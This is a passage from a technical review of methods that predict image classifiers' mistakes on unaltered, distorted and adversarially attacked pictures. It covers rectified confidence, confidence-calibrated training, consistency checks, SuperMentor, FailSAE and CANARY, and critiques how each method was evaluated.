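Here p(x) is the maximum softmax probability and A(x) is a correction between 0 and 1. If the classifier's answer is right, A should be 1. If the classifier gives "cat" 0.6 and "dog" 0.3 for a picture of a dog, A should be 0.5, which makes R equal to 0.3. A small network computes A from the classifier's internal features, and Pang and colleagues trained it together with the classifier on attacked pictures. Adding this network increased the time for one pass through the training data from 316 seconds to about 320.

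### What an imperfect estimate can guarantee

The estimate doesn't have to be exact. Let A*(x) be the ideal correction, and suppose that A(x) differs from it by at most ξ/2, where ξ is at least 0 and less than 1. The theorem of Pang and colleagues then states:

if p(x) > 1/(2 − ξ), then R(x) > 1/2 for a right answer and R(x) < 1/2 for a wrong one

The condition on p(x) is the same as p(x) · (1 − ξ/2) > 1/2. For a right answer, A* is 1, so A is at least 1 − ξ/2 and R is above one half. For a wrong answer, the true-class probability is at most 1 − p(x), and the error in A adds at most p(x) · ξ/2 to R, so R is at most 1 − p(x) · (1 − ξ/2), which is below one half.

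For example, if A is off by at most 0.2, ξ is 0.4 and the threshold for p(x) is 0.625. With a top probability of 0.7, R is at least 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for a right answer and at most 0.44 for a wrong one. A less accurate correction needs a higher threshold, which approaches 1 as ξ approaches 1.

The guarantee's weakness is that it requires A to be accurate on the picture the attacker submits. An attacker can search for pictures on which A is inaccurate, and the system can't check A's accuracy because ξ depends on the unknown correct class. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only some inputs benefit, about half of the attacked pictures in one test. They estimate that learning A with ξ = 0.1 is about as hard as sorting pictures into 20 classes, but accuracy under every allowed change would be as hard as training a certified classifier. This agrees with Tramèr's theorem.

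In their main comparisons, Pang and colleagues used R alone instead of the pair of thresholds in the theorem. With a standard adversarially trained classifier, the AUROC for natural errors was 0.861, compared with 0.857 for the maximum softmax probability. The accuracy of accepted answers rose from 86.5% to 86.9% on unaltered pictures, and from 57.3% to 58.2% under an attack on the classifier alone with a budget of 8/255. The correction therefore helped only slightly with both kinds of error. Adversarial training had a much larger effect on ordinary accuracy, lowering it from 95.36% to 82.67% before any rejection.

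Pang and colleagues also designed five attacks that tried to raise R while causing a mistake, and report that their method still did better than the alternatives. In another test, they searched for the smallest change that fooled both the classifier and the detector. On average, this took an L2 change of 3.28, compared with 0.87 to fool the classifier alone. But an attack counted as successful only if R was above the median for the training pictures. A detector that accepts 95% of right answers has a much lower threshold, so an attacker could probably evade it with a smaller change.

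Results on distorted pictures were similar. The test used ten distortions, including blur, snow and fog. The classifier was trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances ordinary accuracy against stable answers under attack. The average accuracy of accepted answers across the ten distortions was 74.4% with the maximum softmax probability and 75.2% with R. Accuracy was only 46.0% for changes in contrast, which Ford and colleagues had also found difficult for adversarially trained classifiers.

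### Teaching low confidence on attacked pictures

Ordinary adversarial training teaches the classifier to give the correct class a high probability everywhere within the budget. The classifier isn't trained on inputs outside the budget, and attackers can often find confident mistakes just beyond it. In *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019) trained the classifier to become less confident as a picture moves away from the original, so that a threshold on the maximum softmax probability can reject attacks. They hoped the low confidence would continue beyond the budget.

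Half of each training batch consists of unaltered pictures with their usual labels. For the other half, an attack searches within the budget ε for the change δ that gives some wrong class the highest probability. The label for the attacked picture is a mixture. The correct label has weight λ, and the remaining weight is spread evenly over all K classes:

λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖ / ε))^ρ

Here ‖δ‖ is the L-infinity size of the change, and Stutz and colleagues set ρ to 10. The confidence they ask for falls very quickly, as the values for ten classes show:

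| Share of the budget used | Target for the correct class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.914 | 0.010 |
| 10% | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 50% | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| 100% | 0.100 | 0.100 |

This also avoids a conflict in ordinary adversarial training. If a cat picture and a dog picture lie within ε of each other, adversarial training requires high confidence in both classes for the same pictures. Stutz and colleagues proved, for an example with two points, that their method can classify both correctly while adversarial training must misclassify one.

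The next table gives error rates on CIFAR-10. All rows except the first include only accepted answers, with a threshold that rejects at most 1% of correct answers. The error rates under attack come from the worst result of up to seven attack methods, including some that maximise confidence in a wrong class.

| Test | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Confidence-calibrated training |
|---|---|---|---|
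| Unaltered pictures, no rejection | 8.3% | 16.6% | 10.1% |
| Unaltered pictures | 7.4% | 15.5% | 6.7% |
| Distorted pictures (blur, noise and others) | 12.3% | 16.2% | 8.5% |
| L-infinity attack, 0.03 (used in training) | 100% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L-infinity attack, 0.06 | 100% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2 attack, 2.0 | 100% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| Any change to a border three pixels wide | 96.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

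Confidence-calibrated training reduced accuracy much less than adversarial training did, and withstood some new types of attack better. It was slightly worse against the attack used in training, and neither method offered much protection when the L-infinity budget doubled. The Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues did even worse, with an error rate of 94.1% at a budget of 0.03, even though Stutz and colleagues attacked only the classifier's outputs, not the detector's distance score.

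The method also made natural errors easier to catch at this strict threshold. Judging by the error rates, the detector rejected about 37% of natural errors after confidence-calibrated training, 13% after ordinary training and 9% after adversarial training. Pang and colleagues found a less favourable result over all thresholds. The maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.806 for natural errors after confidence-calibrated training, compared with 0.857 after standard adversarial training. Both results can be correct, because a score can identify some obvious mistakes and still rank the rest badly. When Pang and colleagues added their correction to confidence-calibrated training, the AUROC rose to 0.909, by far their largest gain on natural errors with this network design.

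Testing these classifiers requires a thorough search for attacks. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the best single attack run caused an error rate of 23.6%, but the worst case over 84 runs was 39.1%. Chen and colleagues later found a stronger single attack, which lowered robust accuracy with detection on CIFAR-10 from 43.7% to 27.7% at a budget of 8/255, and from 38.2% to 8.8% at 16/255. These figures are close to the worst cases that Stutz and colleagues had already reported for slightly smaller budgets, so the new attack mainly shows that relying on one attack method can be misleading.

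### When rejecting an altered picture has a cost

Tramèr's measure does not penalise a system for rejecting an altered picture, so a system can score well by rejecting pictures it could have classified. Chen and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that rejects a slightly altered speed-limit sign and needs a person to step in. They also found this behaviour in a classifier given confidence-calibrated training on MNIST. It rejected only 1.82% of unaltered digits, and its robust accuracy with detection was 75.5% at a budget of 0.4. Yet for 99.3% of the digits, a change of at most 0.02 was enough to make it reject. This follows from the training labels, because if ε is 0.3 during training, a change of 0.02 already lowers the target for the correct class to about 0.55.

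Chen and colleagues therefore charge for a rejection according to the size r of the change. Their step cost is 1 for changes up to a chosen fraction of the budget and 0 for larger ones. Their ramp cost falls gradually:

cost of rejection = (1 − r/ε)^t

With ε = 8/255 and t = 2, rejecting an unaltered picture gives a loss of 1, the same as a wrong answer. The loss for rejecting a picture falls to 0.56 if it was changed by 2/255, 0.25 if it was changed by 4/255, and 0 if the change uses the whole budget. For each picture, the attacker chooses the change that causes the greatest loss, through either an accepted wrong answer or a high-loss rejection. The total robust loss is the average of these losses over all pictures. If the step loss applies only to rejections of unaltered pictures, the total equals 1 minus robust accuracy with detection.

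### Checking whether nearby pictures get the same answer

To keep both costs low, Chen and colleagues use consistent-prediction rejection, which rejects pictures close to the boundary between two classes. On CIFAR-10 it works as follows:

1. Run an adversarially trained classifier on the picture and record its answer.
2. Change the picture in ten small steps, each chosen to make that answer less likely. Stay within an L-infinity distance of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255.
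3. Run the classifier on the changed picture.
4. If the answer is different, reject the original picture. Otherwise, accept the original answer.

Unlike the image-flip detector, which makes the same change to every picture, this check searches for the most damaging change to each picture. It is a practical version of Tramèr's conversion from a classifier to a detector. The check needs no training, but it depends on a classifier whose answers on ordinary pictures usually stay the same under the search. It also makes each answer slower, since every search step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network.

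An example shows how the check avoids unnecessary rejections. A cat picture is at 0 on a line, the classifier switches from "cat" to "dog" at 6, and an attacker can move the picture by up to 8. Without rejection, the attacker can cause a wrong answer by moving the picture past 6. If the system rejects everything within 2 of the boundary, it still answers "cat" up to 4 and rejects from 4 to 8. The attacker can no longer cause a wrong answer, and must move the picture at least half the allowed distance to force a rejection. A wider rejection zone would stop larger attacks but would also reject smaller changes.

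The table gives total robust loss on CIFAR-10 under strong adaptive attacks. "Free" means that rejecting a picture adds to the loss only when the picture is unaltered, and "ramp" uses t = 2.

| Method | 8/255, free | 8/255, ramp | 16/255, free | 16/255, ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, maximum softmax probability | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, maximum softmax probability | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.849 | 0.849 |
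| Confidence-calibrated training | 0.723 | 0.984 | 0.912 | 0.998 |
| Rectified confidence | 0.512 | 0.518 | 0.887 | 0.887 |
| Adversarial training, consistency check | 0.433 | 0.443 | 0.829 | 0.836 |
| TRADES, consistency check | 0.429 | 0.438 | 0.781 | 0.787 |

Chen and colleagues report that total robust loss on CIFAR-10 fell by at least 7.3%. This is a relative reduction, from 0.849 to 0.787 in the last column, and the attacker still succeeds on most pictures at that budget. At 8/255, the loss fell by at least 12.8%. On MNIST, however, where small changes are easy to classify correctly, the check had a higher loss than simpler methods under the ramp cost at the training budget.

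Rectified confidence did no better than the maximum softmax probability in this comparison. Its robust accuracy with detection was 48.8%, against 50.0% for the simpler score with standard adversarial training. The difference is only 12 of the 1,000 test pictures, but the comparison did not show the advantage that Pang and colleagues had reported under their own adaptive attacks.

Testing the consistency check also required an attack adapted to it. With TRADES, the system's robust accuracy with detection was 61.5% under AutoAttack and 57.2% under an attack designed to make both the submitted picture and its changed copy look like the same wrong class. The attacker can't calculate exact gradients through the search, so Chen and colleagues used an approximation, and a better attack might lower the figure. The system also rejects some pictures that the classifier would have labelled correctly.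 If every rejection counted as a failure, at most 45.9% of pictures would be safe, compared with 48.7% for the TRADES classifier without the check.

The check's improvement against attacks didn't extend to natural errors. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, it was about as good as the maximum softmax probability. The TRADES classifier was right on 82.1% of pictures without rejection. With the check, the system answered 90.4% of pictures and was right on 86.3% of those. With the maximum softmax probability, it answered the same share and was right on 86.6%. By these figures, the check caught about 31% of natural errors and the maximum softmax probability about 32%, while each rejected about 5% of right answers.

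### Follow-up work in 2026

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared adversarial training methods on unaltered, attacked and distorted pictures, and measured how well each classifier's uncertainty ranked its answers. Several methods raised accuracy under attack but made this ranking worse, which makes the remaining mistakes harder for a detector to find.

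Sournac and colleagues train the network to output an amount of evidence for each class. The system adds 1 to each amount and divides by the new total to get probabilities. With three classes, evidence of 8, 0 and 0 gives the first class a probability of 9/11, or 0.82. Evidence of 0.8, 0 and 0 gives it only 1.8/3.8, or 0.47, so weak evidence leads to a doubtful answer that the system can reject. During training, the network learns to keep the evidence stable under attacks designed to change it as much as possible. Sournac and colleagues report a better balance between robustness and ranking than earlier adversarial training methods, but their listed baselines do not include confidence-calibrated training, rectified confidence or the consistency check.

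*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) returns to leaving the classifier unchanged. It trains a copy of the classifier, called the verifier, to recover the correct class of attacked pictures. The system rejects an answer if the verifier gives it too low a probability. On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept its accuracy of 93.0%, while the verifier alone reached 85.7%.

Thresholds were set to reject about 5% of unaltered pictures. When the attacker knew about the verifier, 57% of successful L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, the same as in training, got past it. For an L2 attack with a budget of 3.0, six times RobustBench's, the figure was 96%. All of these attacks started from pictures the classifier had classified correctly, so the results don't show how well the verifier detects natural errors.

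## Error predictors tested on mistakes, unfamiliar inputs and attacks together (2022 to 2026)

By 2022, researchers in four fields were designing scores for deciding when to trust a classifier's answer: mistake detection, detection of unfamiliar inputs, selective classification and uncertainty measurement. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that all four fields claimed the same goal, catching a classifier's failures in real use, but tested their methods separately. They called for judging every score on one task, separating the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones, whatever caused the errors.

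### One task and one measure

Jaeger and colleagues evaluated systems by the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC, which averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. AUROC is less suitable for comparing complete systems because it measures only how well confidence scores rank right answers above mistakes. Suppose a new training method makes a classifier get 100 more pictures wrong, all with very low confidence. AUROC rises because these mistakes are easy to rank below the right answers, although the classifier is now worse. AURC also counts the extra mistakes.

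The ten invented pictures used earlier to explain AUROC can also show how AURC works. The system first answers only the picture with the highest maximum softmax probability, then the top two, and so on:

| Pictures answered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Selective risk | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.40 |

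The average of the bottom row is 0.22, and lower is better. Even a perfect ranking would give 0.11, because the four wrong answers are still included at the end. Shin and Kim subtract this best possible value to make it easier to compare how well scores work on classifiers of different accuracy. The result here is an excess AURC of 0.11.

Jaeger and colleagues tested scores on ordinary test pictures, distorted pictures, unfamiliar varieties of known classes and new classes. The maximum softmax probability did best overall, ahead of many newer and more complicated scores. Their main study covered mistakes and unfamiliar inputs but not attacks.

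*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* studied the same question with an even narrower set of failures. It compared nine confidence scores on six medical image datasets, using only images like those the classifiers were trained on.

### A second network that predicts the first one's mistakes

Han and Zhang included attacks in 2025. They trained a second network, the mentor, to predict whether a classifier would get a picture wrong. The mentor receives only the picture, not the classifier's answer or confidence.

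They built it as follows:

1. Freeze a trained classifier and run it on unaltered, distorted or attacked pictures.
2. Label each picture "right" or "wrong" according to the classifier's answer.
3. Take a network already trained on ImageNet and give it two outputs. One imitates the classifier's scores for all the classes, and the other estimates the chance that the classifier is right.
4. Train both outputs together, then use only the second to predict errors.

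The training loss combines the two tasks:

L = α · L_r + (1 − α) · L_d, with α = (n/N)^q

L_r is the loss for predicting whether the classifier is right or wrong, L_d is the loss for imitating the classifier, n is the current pass through the data and N is the total number of passes (30). With q = 1, the setting for CIFAR-10, training starts almost entirely with imitation and ends with error prediction alone. The two tasks have equal weight after 15 passes. Removing imitation lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 64.9% to 59.3% in one set of tests.

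Han and Zhang trained mentors on 70% of the pictures in a standard test or validation set and tested them on the other 30%. They kept all altered copies of a picture on the same side of this split, so no version of a test picture was used in training.

They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of the classifier's right answers that the mentor labels right and the share of its wrong answers that the mentor labels wrong. A mentor that always predicted "right" would score 50%, the same as guessing, however accurate the classifier was.

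### Attacked pictures as training examples

Han and Zhang trained each mentor to predict a classifier's errors on one of three kinds of picture: unaltered, distorted (by noise, blur, spatter or stronger colours), or altered by an attack. They then tested every mentor on all three kinds. Mentors trained on attacked pictures did best on average on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, for both classifier designs and both mentor designs.

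On CIFAR-10, a mentor trained on a single attack reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.3%. Adding unaltered pictures and pictures with one type of noise raised this to 77.5% but tripled the number of training examples. Training on all nine kinds of test picture raised it to 78.4%. Han and Zhang call these gains marginal and conclude that the classifier's errors on unaltered, noisy and attacked pictures overlap considerably. The total gain is not negligible, though, because guessing scores 50%, so the mentor's advantage over guessing grew by about a sixth, from 24.3 to 28.4 percentage points.

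The mentor had to be trained on a weak attack. Han and Zhang used PIFGSM, which changes patches of neighbouring pixels together, with a budget of 1/255. When they raised the budget for the training pictures to 8/255, the mentor's average accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 74.3% to 49.7%, about the same as guessing. The experiment changed the training pictures, so it doesn't show that a mentor trained on weak attacks fails on strong ones.

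Han and Zhang suggest that a slightly attacked picture helps the mentor learn where right answers turn into wrong ones, because the picture stays close to the classifier's decision boundary. A strong attack moves the picture further away. It also makes the classifier get more pictures wrong, which leaves the mentor fewer right answers to learn from and may add to the problem.

The mentor's design also affected its accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 classifier, a mentor based on a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, averaged 73.1% accuracy after training on attacked images. A mentor based on ResNet50, an older design, averaged 61.9%.

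### SuperMentor against the maximum softmax probability

SuperMentor, the final version, is a vision transformer trained only on the weak PIFGSM attack. The table gives its balanced accuracy for a ResNet50 classifier on ImageNet. The table also includes steep slope loss, which had the best average among the older methods. That method trains a network on ordinary pictures to recognise trustworthy answers.

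| Test pictures | Maximum softmax probability, threshold 0.7 | Steep slope loss | SuperMentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 77.5% | 68.6% | 73.3% |
| Distorted, average of four types | 73.2% | 68.4% | 69.0% |
| PGD attack | 50.3% | 64.7% | 73.1% |
| Jitter attack | 50.4% | 63.2% | 70.3% |
| PIFGSM attack | 53.6% | 67.9% | 75.4% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack | 70.0% | 63.4% | 67.4% |
| Published average | 65.1% | 66.7% | 70.4% |

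SuperMentor's lead comes from its results on attacks. The maximum softmax probability did better on unaltered and distorted pictures, and a threshold of 0.9 raised its accuracy on unaltered ones to 78.7%. It did no better than guessing against PGD and Jitter, but it beat SuperMentor on Carlini and Wagner's attack, which often leaves the classifier with low confidence.

Ordinary mistakes, those on unaltered pictures, make up only 4% of the published average. Han and Zhang used three strengths of each distortion and attack, so the average covers 12 sets of distorted pictures, 12 sets of attacked pictures and one set of unaltered pictures. If the three kinds of picture counted equally, SuperMentor would score 71.3% and the maximum softmax probability 68.9%, a lead less than half as large as the published one.

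The comparison also uses a fixed threshold for the maximum softmax probability instead of measuring how well it ranks inputs across all thresholds. Tuning the threshold on labelled pictures might give a better result.

SuperMentor would still reject many right answers. Suppose it correctly identifies 73.3% of right answers and 73.3% of wrong ones on 10,000 unaltered ImageNet pictures, of which the classifier gets 2,387 wrong. It would catch about 1,750 errors but also reject about 2,030 right answers. Accepting only the remaining 62% of answers would reduce the error rate from 24% to 10%.

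SuperMentor did much better on images of colorectal tissue, where its balanced accuracy on unaltered images was 88.5%, compared with 85.3% for steep slope loss and 72.5% for the best of three thresholds on the maximum softmax probability. A mentor can therefore detect ordinary mistakes better than the classifier's confidence does, though it didn't on ImageNet. On tissue images with exaggerated colours, SuperMentor's accuracy was only 56.9%.

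Mentors also worked on classifiers they had not learned from. When Han and Zhang trained a mentor on a ResNet50 classifier's mistakes and tested it on a vision transformer's, or the reverse, accuracy usually changed little. One reason is that the two classifiers share many mistakes. The vision transformer also got wrong 2,225 (62%) of the 3,577 unaltered ImageNet test pictures that ResNet50 got wrong. A mentor may therefore learn, in part, which pictures are hard for classifiers in general.

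### Who the attacks were trying to fool

All the attacks on SuperMentor's test pictures targeted only the classifier. Three of the four attack methods were new to SuperMentor, and the largest test budget was 8/255, eight times the training budget. But all four methods calculate their changes from the classifier's gradients, so the test attacks still resembled the training attack.

Han and Zhang argue that the classifier and mentor have different weaknesses because they learn different tasks. Their evidence is an attacked photograph of a brambling in which the mentor still focuses on the bird even though the classifier mislabels it. This suggests that a change aimed at the classifier won't necessarily fool the mentor. But a change aimed at both might still work, and Carlini and Wagner had already found such changes for detectors that were neural networks.

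An attacker might not need access to the trained mentor. Mentors work across different classifiers, so the attacker could train their own on another classifier's mistakes and try to evade that one first. Nobody has tested how well this would work against SuperMentor.

### Reading the inside of a vision-language model

*FailSAE* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) predicts the mistakes of CLIP and similar vision-language models using what the models compute from a picture, whereas a mentor uses the picture itself. These models learn from pictures paired with text. They can classify a picture without further training by comparing it with a short description of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and choosing the best match.

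FailSAE uses a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites another network's internal numbers as a much longer list in which most entries are zero. Researchers often find that individual entries correspond to something recognisable, such as an acoustic guitar or a pool table. If z is a list of internal numbers and h is the longer list, the autoencoder learns by reducing

‖z′ − z‖² + λ · Σ|h_i|

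where z′ is its attempt to rebuild z from h. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction. The second penalises large or numerous entries in h, and λ sets the balance between the two.

To assess one picture, FailSAE takes these steps:

1. Take the internal numbers for every patch of the picture from CLIP's second-to-last layer.
2. Use the autoencoder to turn each patch's numbers into a list of 49,152 entries.
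3. Average these lists over the whole picture and keep only the 300 largest entries.
4. Feed those entries to a small network that chooses between "correct", "ordinary error", "error on a distorted picture" and "error caused by an attack".

Ma and colleagues first trained the autoencoder alone, then the small network alone, and finally both together. On ImageNet, AUROC was 0.646 for a predictor that used CLIP's internal numbers directly, 0.702 with an autoencoder that had not been trained to predict errors, and 0.814 after all three stages. Much of the improvement therefore came from the last stage, which adapted the autoencoder to the task.

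The next table gives results for one CLIP model. To calculate AUROC, Ma and colleagues combined the three types of error into one class.

| Data set | SuperMentor, AUROC | FailSAE, AUROC | FailSAE, false positive rate at 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.917 | 0.939 | 32.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.806 | 0.856 | 55.5% |
| ImageNet | 0.776 | 0.814 | 64.6% |

Ma and colleagues don't state whether the last column treats errors or correct answers as positives. If errors are the positives, catching 95% of them on ImageNet means also rejecting 64.6% of correct answers. If correct answers are the positives, accepting 95% of them means also accepting 64.6% of errors. Either result would be hard to accept in a system that people rely on.

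The method worked less well on other models. On ImageNet, its AUROC was 0.750 for a second CLIP model, 0.709 for a larger one and 0.705 for SigLIP, a similar model. The comparison also leaves out maximum softmax probability, which had beaten SuperMentor on ordinary mistakes, so it doesn't show whether FailSAE improves on the simplest score.

### When one combined figure hides the mistakes

FailSAE's AUROC was measured on a mixture of unaltered, distorted and attacked pictures. A detector can score well on such a mixture even if it can't find mistakes within any one group.

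Suppose a test contains 1,000 unaltered pictures, of which the classifier gets 50 wrong, and 1,000 attacked pictures, of which it gets 950 wrong. A detector gives every attacked picture the same high suspicion score and every unaltered picture the same low one. Its AUROC is then 0.5 within each group but 0.95 on the two groups combined, because most wrong answers are on attacked pictures and most right ones are on unaltered pictures.

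FailSAE may benefit from this effect, since its training rewards it for recognising the source of an error. But it can't simply be identifying altered pictures, because an altered picture that CLIP still classifies correctly is labelled "correct". Ma and colleagues give only combined AUROC figures, and separate ones for the three kinds of picture would show how much the mixture helps.

FailSAE's results for naming the type of error are also modest. On ImageNet, it recognised an average of 67.2% of the cases in each of its four categories. On CIFAR-10, its overall accuracy was 88.0%, but its average across the four categories was 66.3%, so its accuracy on at least some error types was well below 88.0%.

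FailSAE was trained and tested on the same two attack methods, PGD and a patch attack, which alters one region of the picture. The attacks targeted the vision-language model but not FailSAE, so the results apply to known types of attack by someone who is unaware of the detector.

### A similar change inside the model

Ma and colleagues also used the autoencoder to compare what happens inside CLIP when it is right and when it is wrong. They divided the autoencoder's entries into two groups. Class-specific entries respond mainly to pictures of one or a few classes, while ambiguous entries respond to many classes or to a visual style. They then listed the 1,000 entries that were active most often for each outcome:

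| Outcome | Class-specific entries | Ambiguous entries |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 703 | 297 |
| Ordinary error | 586 | 414 |
| Error on a distorted picture | 616 | 384 |
| Error caused by an attack | 627 | 373 |

All three types of error involved fewer class-specific entries, so a detector can use this drop as a common sign of error. The drop was largest for ordinary errors and smallest for attacks.

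This is weaker evidence in the earlier debate over whether the two kinds of error have the same cause, because a loss of class-specific activity could have several causes. The counts also describe large groups of pictures, so they don't show how reliably the shift appears in a single picture. An attacker who knew about the shift could try to activate more class-specific entries for the wrong class.

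FailSAE can sometimes help correct an error as well as detect it. When it flags a possible patch attack, it covers one part of the picture at a time and checks whether its estimate that CLIP is correct rises above 0.85. If so, it leaves that part covered and runs CLIP again. On ImageNet, this corrected 81.2% of the failures caused by patch attacks. The approach is better suited to attacks confined to one region than to small changes spread over the whole picture.

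In *Towards Efficient and General-Purpose Few-Shot Misclassification Detection for Vision-Language Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) adapt CLIP, a vision-language model, to detect its own mistakes using 1 to 16 pictures per class. They cut random pieces from each picture and pick the one that least matches its class description, such as a corner that shows only background. Training then moves the class descriptions away from these pieces, so that CLIP becomes less confident when there is little evidence for a class. The error score is still the maximum softmax probability. They tested the method on ImageNet and related datasets with different kinds of pictures, but did not set out to detect attacks.

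### One score for mistakes and another for unfamiliar inputs

Some of the newest tests still cover only mistakes and unfamiliar inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, argue that a single score can't handle both well. They use one score to decide whether the input is familiar and another for whether the answer is likely right. The system answers only if both scores pass their thresholds.

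They measure the result with a version of the F1 score, which combines two shares. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, and recall is the share of all familiar pictures that the system accepts and classifies correctly:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a test has 1,000 familiar pictures and 200 unfamiliar ones. The system accepts 800 familiar pictures, of which it gets 760 right, and 40 unfamiliar ones. Precision is 760/840, or 0.90, recall is 0.76, and F1 is 0.83. Li and colleagues call the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds DS-F1 (DS for "double scoring"). Their second measure, DS-AURC, uses the pair of thresholds with the lowest selective risk at each level of coverage. It counts every accepted unfamiliar picture as an error.

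The table gives AURC (lower is better) for the maximum softmax probability, the Mahalanobis distance that Lee and colleagues introduced in 2018, and the two together. "Near" inputs resemble the training data, while "far" inputs look very different, such as handwritten digits given to a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 photographs.

| Score | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
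|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.203 | 0.368 | 0.241 | 0.098 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.340 | 0.465 | 0.252 | 0.099 |
| Both | 0.202 | 0.355 | 0.226 | 0.077 |

The Mahalanobis distance performed worse than the maximum softmax probability in every column, yet adding it helped. The improvement was largest for far inputs on ImageNet, where AURC fell by about a fifth, and negligible for near inputs on CIFAR-100.

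Two scores can't do worse than one on these measures, because a system can set one threshold so low that it rejects nothing and rely on the other score alone. The measures also use the thresholds that work best on the test data, which a real user can't know in advance. Li and colleagues therefore also tested thresholds chosen on CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 by applying them to CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. Two scores reached an F1 of 0.260, compared with 0.249 for the better single score. With the best thresholds for the test data, the figures would have been 0.319 and 0.303. The second score still helped, but changing the type of unfamiliar input lowered F1 by more than the second score raised it.

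Li and colleagues also looked for a training method that helps with both tasks. An earlier method, SURE, had improved the detection of mistakes but did worse than ordinary training on far inputs. With the maximum softmax probability on CIFAR-100, its DS-AURC for these inputs was 0.393, compared with 0.368 for ordinary training. Their version, SURE+, trains on blended and heavily altered pictures, favours weights that can change slightly without much effect on the loss, and averages the weights during training. It lowered DS-AURC to 0.314 for far inputs and from 0.202 to 0.173 for near ones. Part of this improvement comes from better classification, as accuracy rose from 77.3% to 81.7%.

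None of their test sets contains attacks. Their two steps are not well suited to attacked pictures, which can show a familiar class and look almost exactly like the originals. If an attacked picture passes the first check, the second must catch a mistake that the attack may have led the classifier to make with high confidence.

### Why unusual features don't reveal most mistakes

Shin and Kim tested whether detectors of unfamiliar inputs can also predict classifiers' errors on ImageNet. They used 77 test sets for each classifier. Of these, 75 contained distorted pictures, one contained artistic renditions of objects, and one was the collection of hard but unaltered photographs that includes the swimming alligator.

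The table gives the average AUROC for three classifiers. The three middle rows are methods designed to detect unfamiliar inputs from a network's features.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Distance to the nearest training examples | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
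| ViM | 0.7069 | 0.7761 | 0.7538 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

All three feature methods did worse than the maximum softmax probability, and two did worse than guessing on ViT-B/16. The pattern was similar for action recognition in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), which studied classifiers that combine video with measurements of motion. On Kinetics-600, a large set of video clips, the maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.873 for detecting mistakes, compared with 0.813 for MaxLogit and 0.801 for Energy, two scores from research on unfamiliar inputs. On one of the four data sets, the three scores were about equally good.

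Shin and Kim explain that most feature methods measure how clearly a picture belongs to one class, which the maximum softmax probability already reflects. What remains useful is information that the classifier largely ignores when it chooses a class. Their own method, CANARY, tries to isolate that information:

1. Take the classifier's last internal features for the training pictures that it classified correctly.
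2. Find the 512 main patterns of variation in these features with principal component analysis and remove them.
3. For a new picture, measure the distance between what remains of its features and its 100th-nearest neighbour among training pictures of the predicted class.
4. Compare this distance, and separately the maximum softmax probability, with the values for correctly classified validation pictures.
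5. Combine the two results.

The fourth step turns each measurement into a number between 0 and 1, where a low value means that few correctly classified pictures are so suspicious. If s_m is the number for the maximum softmax probability and s_r the number for the distance, the trust score is

S = w · ln s_m + (1 − w) · ln s_r

Suppose a picture has an average maximum softmax probability, so s_m is 0.5. Its distance is larger than for 99% of correctly classified pictures, so s_r is 0.01. With w = 0.7, S is −1.87. If the distance were also average, S would be −0.69. The unusual features make the answer look much less trustworthy. With w = 0.95, they would lower S only to −0.89. Shin and Kim choose w on ordinary validation pictures. The best value was 0.95 for classifiers whose maximum softmax probability was already very good and 0.70 for EfficientNet-B4.

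CANARY did at least as well as the maximum softmax probability in 382 of 385 comparisons across five classifiers, and only slightly worse in the other three. The gains were also small, with AUROC rising by 0.0008 on ViT-B/16 and 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4, so CANARY's main advantage is that adding it almost never makes detection worse.

These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues. Li and colleagues counted any answer to an unfamiliar picture as wrong, so recognising such pictures helped directly. In Shin and Kim's tests, a classifier could still be right about a blurred picture or a drawing, so rejecting a picture for looking unusual could discard a correct answer. In both studies, a measure of unusual features was more useful alongside the maximum softmax probability than in place of it.

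Shin and Kim leave attacks to future work. They acknowledge that CANARY can't detect a confident mistake when the picture's features look typical of the wrong class. An attacker would try to cause this kind of mistake. Like the 2016 detector that Carlini and Wagner evaded, CANARY also relies on low-ranked components, although it finds them in the network's features instead of in pixels. An attacker who knew about CANARY could likewise try to leave those components unchanged, but no one has reported such a test.

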